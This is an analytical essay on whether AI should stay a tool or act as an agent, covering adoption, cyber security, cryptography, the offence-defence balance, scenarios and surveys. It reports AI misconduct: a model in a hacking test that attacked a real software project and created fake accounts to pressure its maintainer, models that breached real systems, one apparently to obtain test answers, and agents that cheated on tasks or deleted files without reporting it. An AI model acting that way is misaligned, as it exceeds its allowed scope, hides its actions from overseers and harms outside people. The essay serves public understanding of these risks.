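In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to spread in three stages. First, firms use agents for separate tasks within the existing process. Then agents take over the routine steps, and people spend their time on judgement and oversight. Finally, firms rebuild the process around the agents.

Firms are moving from assistance to delegation, but they are at very different stages. Anthropic took roughly a year and a half to reach the third stage, from the release of Claude Code in early 2025 to the autumn of 2026. Few firms are likely to match that pace, because Anthropic makes the agent, employs people who are unusually good at directing it, and mostly produces software.

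Elsewhere, companies were often disappointed at first. Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive, said the excitement about business agents in 2025 "turned out to be mostly premature", VentureBeat reports, because many trial projects never went into regular use. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57 per cent of organisations said they used agents for work with several steps, but only 16 per cent for processes that cross departments or run from start to finish. Anthropic sells agents, so these figures may well be high. By November, the companies Anthropic interviewed were reporting that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, which suggests that some had reached the second or third stage.

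According to City AM, Anthropic's researchers expect the use of AI to lag behind its abilities for years because of legal limits, technical problems and the need for human oversight. The cases here suggest the delay will be shortest where a firm can easily check the result and undo a mistake. A programmer can rerun the tests, and a company can check a document against its rules. A hospital can't undo a missed diagnosis, so it will probably keep paying someone to sign the report long after most software companies have stopped reading every line of code.

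## Security when helpful and hostile actors use the same tools

An AI system can cause harm by doing something nobody asked for or by doing what somebody asked. An agent told to cut a firm's storage costs might delete files that another team needs. An agent might also produce 10,000 convincing fake invoices at a fraudster's request. Keeping AI a tool helps prevent the mistaken deletions, because a person sees each one before it happens. It does little to prevent the fraud, because the fraudster is the person who approves the invoices.

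A model that always obeyed its user could make misuse worse, because it would carry out requests that AI companies now train their models to refuse. A developer can make a model put the company's rules ahead of the user's wishes, but this protection is as necessary for a tool as for an agent.

### When an agent exceeds its task

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that in the most serious case,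 the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This was not simple disobedience, because AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). At first, its researchers could not tell whether the agent thought its targets were part of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated the people it was attacking as simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other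 companies' models.

The last finding is unusually direct evidence for keeping AI a tool. The same model could answer a question correctly and then do the wrong thing when left to act. Someone who had to approve its plan could have asked it the question first. But a reviewer who saw only a request to submit a code change, and not what the code did, might well have approved it.

Operators have also made mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and the connection was live. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents had been rare at Anthropic, though most of those transcripts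 probably gave the model no chance to reach anyone outside. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, apparently to find the answers to a test.

More ordinary work produces milder versions of the same behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on everyday tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repeats of each variant. In one of them, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The results for five of the 20 models, some of them from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026),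 cover a very wide range:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These scenarios give an agent an opportunity to cheat, so the rates don't apply to all work, and the differences between models matter more. On 1,000 tasks like these, a firm could expect about 8 cases of cheating from the best agent and 628 from the worst. Developers can therefore greatly reduce this danger without giving up agents, and a firm may gain more safety by changing its model than by adding an approval step that its staff ignore. But 8 in 1,000 is far too many if each case could empty a bank account. A model might also behave better in these tests than in real work if it can tell them apart.

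### When the agent does as it is told

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

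The hackers were approvers on Safin and Balta's scale. They controlled the important steps, as many proposals for safe AI recommend that humans do, and they used that control to choose their victims. The case can be explained without assuming that the AI had goals of its own.

Agency still reduced the human work the attack required. If each campaign took people only 15 per cent of the hours it used to, the same team could run between six and seven campaigns in the time one used to take. With a tool that only gave advice, the hackers would have had to carry out every step themselves. So a world without agents would probably have fewer attacks of this kind, as long as criminals and spies couldn't build agents either. The wrapper argument implies that they could, using any capable model they control.

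Warnings grew more urgent during 2026. In June, security officials from the Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries that share intelligence, said in a joint statement that the threat could be months away and urged leaders to use AI for defence, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter with a similar message. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they expected AI to make sophisticated attacks cheaper, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the targets. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they stand to gain if the warnings alarm customers. The warnings are also forecasts, and give little evidence of how much damage AI-assisted attacks had done by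 then.

In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a test on a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models found a way in and used it. A company could run the same test on its own network to learn what to repair. Genewein and colleagues' example of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches, also illustrates the helpful use of this ability.

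Allowing AI to find flaws but not exploit them wouldn't help much. If a report describes a flaw well enough for an engineer to fix it, an attacker can often learn from it where to start. Cyber security is therefore a clear case of dual use, where one capability serves helpful and harmful purposes, and the line between a tool and an agent doesn't separate the helpful uses from the harmful ones.

### The dispute over codebreaking

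The encryption that protects bank payments and private messages relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. A better method for solving such a problem can weaken every system that depends on it.

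AI models have become good at looking for these methods. In July 2026 Anthropic published improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

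The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. But three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the United States, had called the discoveries "a significant threat". That same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies had jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, because if a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them in ten years, a weakness that nobody can yet exploit already matters for secrets that have to last that long.

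It is unclear what the government asked the companies to do next. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause the research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. The companies had reportedly told officials that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Two days later, the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' statement didn't announce one.

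Some of the leading experts on cryptography oppose a pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should be careful about what they disclose but should not slow down, because others will make the same discoveries and because people come to trust codes that survive attacks. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Willison (2026) quotes another cryptographer, Matthew Green, who thinks the timing is nearly ideal because the world is already replacing its old codes and it is useful to learn now whether the replacements are sound.

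Whether a friendly laboratory should pause to improve its security before looking for weaknesses in encryption depends largely on how close rivals are. Suppose a rival would find a weakness independently in three years, and replacing the affected encryption takes two years from the day the laboratory finds it. If the laboratory finds it today, replacement finishes a year before the rival's discovery. If it first pauses for 18 months, replacement finishes six months after the rival's discovery. But if it doesn't pause and its finding is stolen after a year, the thief can use it for a year before replacement is complete. If the pause would prevent that theft, it reduces the expected time at risk only if the theft was more than 50 per cent likely. If the rival is ten years away, the pause is better even if the chance of theft is small.

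Goldwasser's argument is strong if rivals are close, and the officials' reported worry is strong if rivals are far behind. Neither side has published evidence of how close rivals are. Keeping AI a tool wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because a system like Scientist AI that only answered questions could discover the same mathematics.

### Persuasion and biology

Charities and con artists both need to persuade strangers to give them money. An AI that can write a moving appeal for a charity can also write one for a con artist, and it can talk to thousands of people at once.

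Influence can also be covert. Suppose the owner of a popular chatbot secretly made it argue against an economic policy whenever the subject came up. If 51 per cent of voters supported the policy and the chatbot turned two in every hundred voters against it, the policy would lose a referendum.

Such a campaign would be hard to spot, because each answer could look reasonable by itself. But it could work only when the subject came up, and a few mild arguments might persuade hardly anyone. Fraud is simpler, since a con artist may need only one conversation and doesn't have to hide that the conversation is about money.

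Requiring a person to approve what the AI does gives the listener no protection here, because even a chatbot that can only talk can cause the harm through its words.

In biology, too, knowledge that helps a researcher understand a disease or develop a vaccine may also help someone cause an outbreak. Gray Swan tests how well models' safeguards block requests for such help, and even some of the newest models sometimes fail. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can also reduce the risk by, for example, controlling access to the machines and services that make genetic material. Defence is slower than in software, because a company can send a patch to a million computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before anyone can receive it.

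### When more capability favours defenders

The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in some conflicts, including the search for software flaws, improvement on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

A small example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders use equally good AI to look for them. If each side finds a share *p* of the flaws, independently of the other, and defenders fix everything they find, the number that attackers know about and can still use is on average:

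100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

In practice, defenders don't fix everything. Hospitals run old equipment, and people put off updates. The last column is based on the assumption that defenders fix only 80 per cent of what they find.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
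| 99% | 1 | 21 |

Attackers gain as AI improves from poor to middling. Further improvement helps defenders, but only if they install the fixes. Once AI can find almost every flaw, nearly all the damage comes from slow repair, and better AI for everyone barely helps. The example is a little too pessimistic because it leaves out the possibility that both sides' AI tends to find the same flaws, in which case defenders would already have fixed most of the flaws attackers knew about.

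An attacker may need only one flaw, though. Even in the table's best case, with an average of one usable flaw, the chance that at least one exists is about 63 per cent. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a single success does. A bank that loses £100,000 to each of ten frauds a year can treat the £1 million as a business expense, but nobody can budget for an engineered pandemic in the same way.

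Suppose 50 groups a year each try to cause a catastrophe, and defenders have a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of at least one success is still about 5 per cent a year, and about 39 per cent over ten years. If AI doubles the number of groups able to try, defenders have to halve each group's chance of success, to 0.05 per cent, to keep the risk where it was.

A rule that AI must always wait for a person may weaken the defence of computer networks. If an automated attack spreads through a company in ten minutes and the person on duty takes half an hour to respond, approval comes too late. Defenders can avoid this by authorising a few limited actions in advance. A program might disconnect an infected laptop from the network immediately, because someone can reconnect it later, but wait for permission before shutting down a hospital's records system. Spam filters have worked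 this way for decades with little controversy.

### Defensive acceleration

In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed choosing which technologies to speed up according to whom they help. He called this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His candidates include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, software that programmers can prove secure, and ways for people to correct misleading claims online.

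Defensive technology is attractive partly because nobody has to decide who the good people are. Filtered air protects everyone who breathes it and is no use as a weapon. Buterin mentions Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and so helped it stay free without dominating its neighbours. He would like technology to give other places similar protection.

This works better for things like air filters than for AI itself. A program that finds software flaws can help a maintainer fix them or a thief exploit them. Defence also tends to attract too little money, because a company that cleans the air in a railway station can't charge everyone who avoids a cold. Governments would probably have to pay for much of it. Defences also take time to build, and in a follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that superintelligence might arrive before they were ready. He suggested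 legal liability and, if that wasn't enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

Keeping AI a tool and d/acc are more complements than alternatives. d/acc reduces the harm that a person can do with an obedient system, a harm that limits on autonomy barely reduce.

### Restricting access

AI companies already give defenders a head start with their most dangerous models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and for defensive work, through Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

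The 100-flaw example suggests that a head start can be very valuable. If defenders' AI finds 99 per cent of flaws while attackers' AI finds 50 per cent, and defenders fix everything they find, attackers find an average of 0.5 unfixed flaws. If attackers have the better AI instead, they find about 50. The advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, so defenders benefit most if they use the time to make repairs.

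Restricting access also shuts out honest users. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a restricted model and ten of them are criminals. A check that turns away nine of the criminals and 5 per cent of everyone else will reject about 500 honest people, or roughly 55 for each criminal it stops. They might include a student who would have found a serious flaw, or a small hospital's only technician, who has no company to vouch for her. Stopping each criminal is worth rejecting 55 honest applicants if the model could help to start an epidemic, but probably not if it is just slightly better at writing scam emails.

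Restriction also concentrates knowledge. The Rupture Brief raises the concern that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only people who know where the internet's cryptography fails. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This may be sensible, and few outsiders could do the work. But secret rules are hard to challenge, and if officials hold back a company's model, the company can't easily show that a rival was treated better.

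### One country with tools and a rival with agents

A government that limited its country to tools would also have to consider what other governments might do. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) summarises a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The dangers it lists include economic and military decline in countries that adopt AI too slowly, and the gradual loss of human decision-making in countries that adopt too much of it.

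RAND's simulations give a rough idea of the decline. In a typical run, Agent World's economy is about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years. If two rivals start equal and each spends 2 per cent of its output on its armed forces, the country with tools would by then have to spend 3.3 per cent to match its rival. Many countries have spent a larger part of their output than that, and allies could share the burden. In RAND's fastest runs, no feasible increase would be enough. These figures assume that the rival's agents work safely, and a rival that suffers a disaster may fall behind.

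Speed could matter sooner than size. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second reaches a ship 20 seconds after radar detects it 20 kilometres away. A sailor who needs 10 seconds to approve the response uses up half the time available. Navies accepted automatic firing long ago for this reason. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself. A country that required human approval for every shot would lose ships to one that did not.

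Speed is much less useful in deciding whether to start a war, and it can be disastrous. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. An automatic system might have passed on the warning as genuine or, if it had the authority, launched missiles in response.

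Cass-Beggs and da Mota fear "hyperwar", a global conflict caused or fueled by competition between AI powers. They recommend limiting AI in key military decisions, and suggest that states consider agreeing in advance on predictable forms of sabotage and retaliation, so that neither side misreads an attack. They cite a stronger version of this idea by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at it.

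A country that kept to tools might welcome the threat of sabotage as a way to hold back a rival without building agents of its own. But the rival could make the same threat. From outside, a data centre that trains a very large tool looks much like one that trains an agent, so the restrained country would find it hard to prove that it was building only tools. Frequent sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent.

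Unilateral restraint works better against national dangers than global ones. If a country bans agents from its own power grid, it gets most of the benefit itself, whatever its rivals do. But suppose each of two countries runs agents that have a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying both. If one country gives up its agents, the yearly risk falls from about 2 per cent to 1 per cent for both. That country loses everything its agents provided, while its rival gets the same reduction in risk and keeps its own agents. The rival might respond by slowing down too, or it might see a chance to win. This is why most proposals for stopping the most dangerous systems rely on international agreements.

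Countries can automate some military decisions and not others, for example by letting machines shoot down missiles but keeping people in charge of launching them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little, because neither country gains much by making that decision a few seconds faster, and each has good reason to want the other to take its time. Similar restraint will be much harder to agree on for drones or cyber attacks, where the side that waits for a person's approval may lose the fight before the approval comes.

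## Scenarios, forecasts and surveys

A scenario is a detailed story about one way the future could go. Planners usually write several and ask how well a policy would work in each. For instance, a government drafting a law on human approval could ask whether the law would still make sense if AI stopped improving in 2028, or if two American companies supplied nearly all of it. This can expose a weakness in the law even though nobody knows which future will happen.

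Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, even though it can make the scenario easier to picture and more convincing. Suppose that a scenario in which AI stays a tool depends on six developments, such as a treaty, effective chip controls and customers who accept slower service. If each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the scenario has a chance of about 12 per cent (0.7 to the power of 6).

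Scenario writers don't usually select for likelihood. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, explains how the office built its first set in 2023. Staff named five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. They removed the implausible and contradictory ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds a sixth uncertainty, the effect on jobs, and gives no probabilities. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test their policies against the scenarios. It therefore can't show whether a British law would keep AI a tool.

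### A future that chooses tools

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, published in 2025, describes two futures up to 2035, one that follows Buterin's d/acc and one that is a world of Tool AI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, wrote both scenarios, and revised them over several rounds of comments. Foresight, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful visions of technology, offers the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

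The Tool AI pathway assumes that people could get many of the benefits expected from AGI by using controllable, often narrow systems, which speed up progress but leave judgement to people. This is plausible for a good deal of science, given what AlphaFold and the hurricane models have done, but much less certain for office work.

People in this future still work, but wages are not their only income, because the pathway includes capital dividend funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories. That implies a lot of automation, so the scenario's idea of a tool is closer to Aguirre's narrow, controllable machine than to RAND's Tool World, where AI can never replace anyone. In the scenario, poverty is still a problem. Someone has to choose this future and keep choosing it while agents are more profitable. In a podcast, the Foresight Institute asked Aguirre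 to test the scenario's incentives and its treatment of liability.

Nearly every expert interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. But Foresight chose the interviewees, and the 13 people it lists as contributors to the pathway include Aguirre himself, so their preference is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

The finding surprised one reader of the launch announcement, who had polled two online forums where people often discuss the dangers of AI. Banning AI agents got little support on LessWrong and one vote out of 39 on the Effective Altruism Forum. A member of the Foresight project replied that the interviewees had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim stage, and might have reacted very differently if it were permanent. They liked it because a society that waits can still build AGI later.

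These results are compatible. The pollster acknowledged that the option implied a permanent ban, and someone can vote against that while hoping that nobody builds more powerful agents for ten years. The polls are also very small. Even if the 39 voters had been a random sample, which they weren't, true support could have been as high as 13 per cent.

### What keeps people in charge

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and by whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems.

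Three of the British and Brussels stories leave AI mostly in an assisting role:

| Scenario | What limits AI's role | Jobs | Firms | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (UK) | Technical limits, legal liability and public opposition | Losses mostly among junior staff | Well-resourced digital firms adopt most, with little extra growth | Defence generally keeps up with attack |
| Augmented Growth (UK) | Law, custom and a shortage of computing power | Many roles go and many appear, so unemployment is stable | Start-ups built around AI overtake slow adopters | Defences stop most large-scale attacks |
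| Plateau, "bright winter" ending (Brussels) | A shortage of good data, then of investment | Most people have time to adapt | Many AI start-ups fold and the biggest companies survive | Cybercrime rises, but large firms are well defended |

Slow Burn and the bright winter mostly depend on AI not improving. In these futures, nobody has to give up much income, because the agents that could have earned it don't exist.

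In the Brussels scenario's other ending, that protection is easily undone. An AI company releases a powerful model for anyone to download but withholds the software that would turn it into a reliable agent. Volunteers quickly write their own, as expected from the wrapper argument. By December 2027, a research group has removed the model's safeguards without making it less capable, and criminals use the modified model to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. Governments then ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they can't recall the copies already online.

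Augmented Growth is more useful for thinking about policy because its AI is very capable. The Government Office for Science rates AI capability at 3 out of 5 in both this scenario and another, Transformation Economy, which means AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. Yet in Augmented Growth, unemployment is stable and pay after inflation grows as fast as it did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the roles people can do remotely, unemployment reaches the level of a recession, and only half of those replaced find new work.

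The office attributes the better outcome to law, social expectations, practical obstacles and scarce computing power. If that is right, how much AI does on its own depends on more than its capability. But the two scenarios can't prove this, because the writers decided how each uncertainty would turn out before writing them. The contrast reflects what the writers think restraint could achieve.

Their conclusion about growth also differs from RAND's. In Transformation Economy, people who lose their jobs or take pay cuts spend less, which cancels nearly all the growth that Britain expected from advanced AI, while much of the profit goes overseas. Under Augmented Growth, the British economy could expand by as much as a third during the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year. RAND's Agent World has neither unemployment nor foreign owners, so it could not produce the Transformation Economy result.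 A country that buys its agents from abroad may therefore lose less by restricting them than RAND's figures suggest, though nobody knows how much less.

None of the British scenarios describes Tool AI in the strict sense. Workers in Augmented Growth direct teams of agents, and the office counts a person as "in the loop" if they keep meaningful oversight or authority over decisions. Even in Slow Burn, many office workers manage several agents and check on them occasionally. The office seems to have assumed that AI would have some agency and asked how closely people would supervise it.

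Augmented Growth also has drawbacks. Many workers lose skills and struggle when the AI fails, and countries suspect one another of breaking the safety standards they agreed on. The arrangement may not last, because the legal and social reasons for keeping people involved could disappear in more and more occupations after 2030.

### Predictions that events could test

The Brussels Plateau scenario is specific enough about 2025 and 2026 to compare with what happened:

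| Prediction | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026 | Broadly right |
| General agents get lost in long tasks | Right at first, then increasingly wrong |
| Money for very large data centres dries up | Wrong; the building boom continued |
| Talk of an AI arms race fades | Wrong; American officials worried that China would steal AI discoveries |
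| Progress levels off by late 2026 | Wrong |

The Government Office for Science cites METR figures showing that the software tasks leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months, though elsewhere the same document gives a doubling time of seven months, from older research. The office cautions that the figures cover programming tasks that models complete only some of the time, and don't imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work.

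The Centre for Future Generations never presented its scenarios as forecasts, and in some of them progress continues, so a wrong prediction in one doesn't discredit the exercise. The error does mean that people who hope a technical limit will keep AI a tool now have to hope for a later one. In Slow Burn, that limit comes after 2028, but AI is still poor at producing new insights in 2030. That was already hard to believe by the end of 2026, when AI models had improved on specialists' attacks on encryption.

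### What forecasters expect

The Centre for Future Generations recommends pairing scenarios with specific, numerical projections. Foresight tried something similar with Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events, by posting questions about milestones in both pathways. The questions stay open until 2030. The $5,000 in prizes went to the eight people who wrote the best comments, which rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts. Aguirre is listed as a member of both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute.

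Other Metaculus questions bear on how long a world of AI tools might last. In June 2026 the median forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033. By July it was November 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters each time. A forecast that moves by more than two years in about a month is a weak basis for a ten-year plan. The July range was also wide, from March 2028 to October 2036. The arrival of such a system would not determine whether people used it as a tool.

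Only 11 people had forecast whether employment in American finance and professional services would fall by more than 1 per cent in any single month before 2030. They gave this a 6 per cent chance, but the question doesn't cover a slower decline. If employment fell by 0.9 per cent every month for a year, more than a tenth of the jobs would disappear without any month crossing the threshold.

Forecasters were doubtful about the kind of treaty that Aguirre's plan needs. In Metaculus' *forecasting ai futures* collection, 140 people put the chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 16 per cent by 2030 and 25 per cent by 2035. Forecasts on a very similar question were 26 and 40 per cent, but only two people had answered it. These figures overstate the chance of a treaty strong enough for Tool AI, because one that only monitored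 AI development would also count.

### What people say they want

Many surveys are less useful here because they don't separate AI that advises from AI that acts. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University in North Carolina, questioned experts between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 82 per cent expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and major social systems within ten years, and 56 per cent thought that AI would by then "influence, guide or control" a very large part of what people decide. That answer covers both a weather forecast, which influences a decision, and an agent that orders stock, which controls one. The experts were not a random sample, and what they expected may be the opposite of what they wanted.

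In 2025, a Stanford team led by Yijia Shao surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. The workers were positive about having an AI agent automate 46 per cent of the tasks. When asked to choose among five levels of human involvement, workers in 47 of the occupations most often chose an equal partnership. These workers wanted to hand over some tasks and share others, so neither a ban on agents nor full automation would match their preferences.

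The public seems cautious about the most powerful systems. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for limits, so its wording deserves some suspicion. The 64 per cent also combines people who would wait with people who would never go ahead, the same distinction that explained the gap between Foresight's interviews and the forum polls.

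AI experts and the public may be closer on control than on whether AI is good for society. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 55 per cent of the public and 57 per cent of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. But only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of the experts. People who want more control might want to approve an agent's actions, or just to be able to turn off an unwanted chatbot.

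Campaigners have also organised around the idea of AI as a tool. A declaration that anyone could sign online in 2026 calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that strengthen people's abilities. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for it. It also demands off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on designs that let AI copy itself or resist being shut down. The signatures indicate organised support, but they don't measure public opinion because the declaration gives people who disagree no way to register their view. The declaration leaves room for AI agents, since it says that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI.
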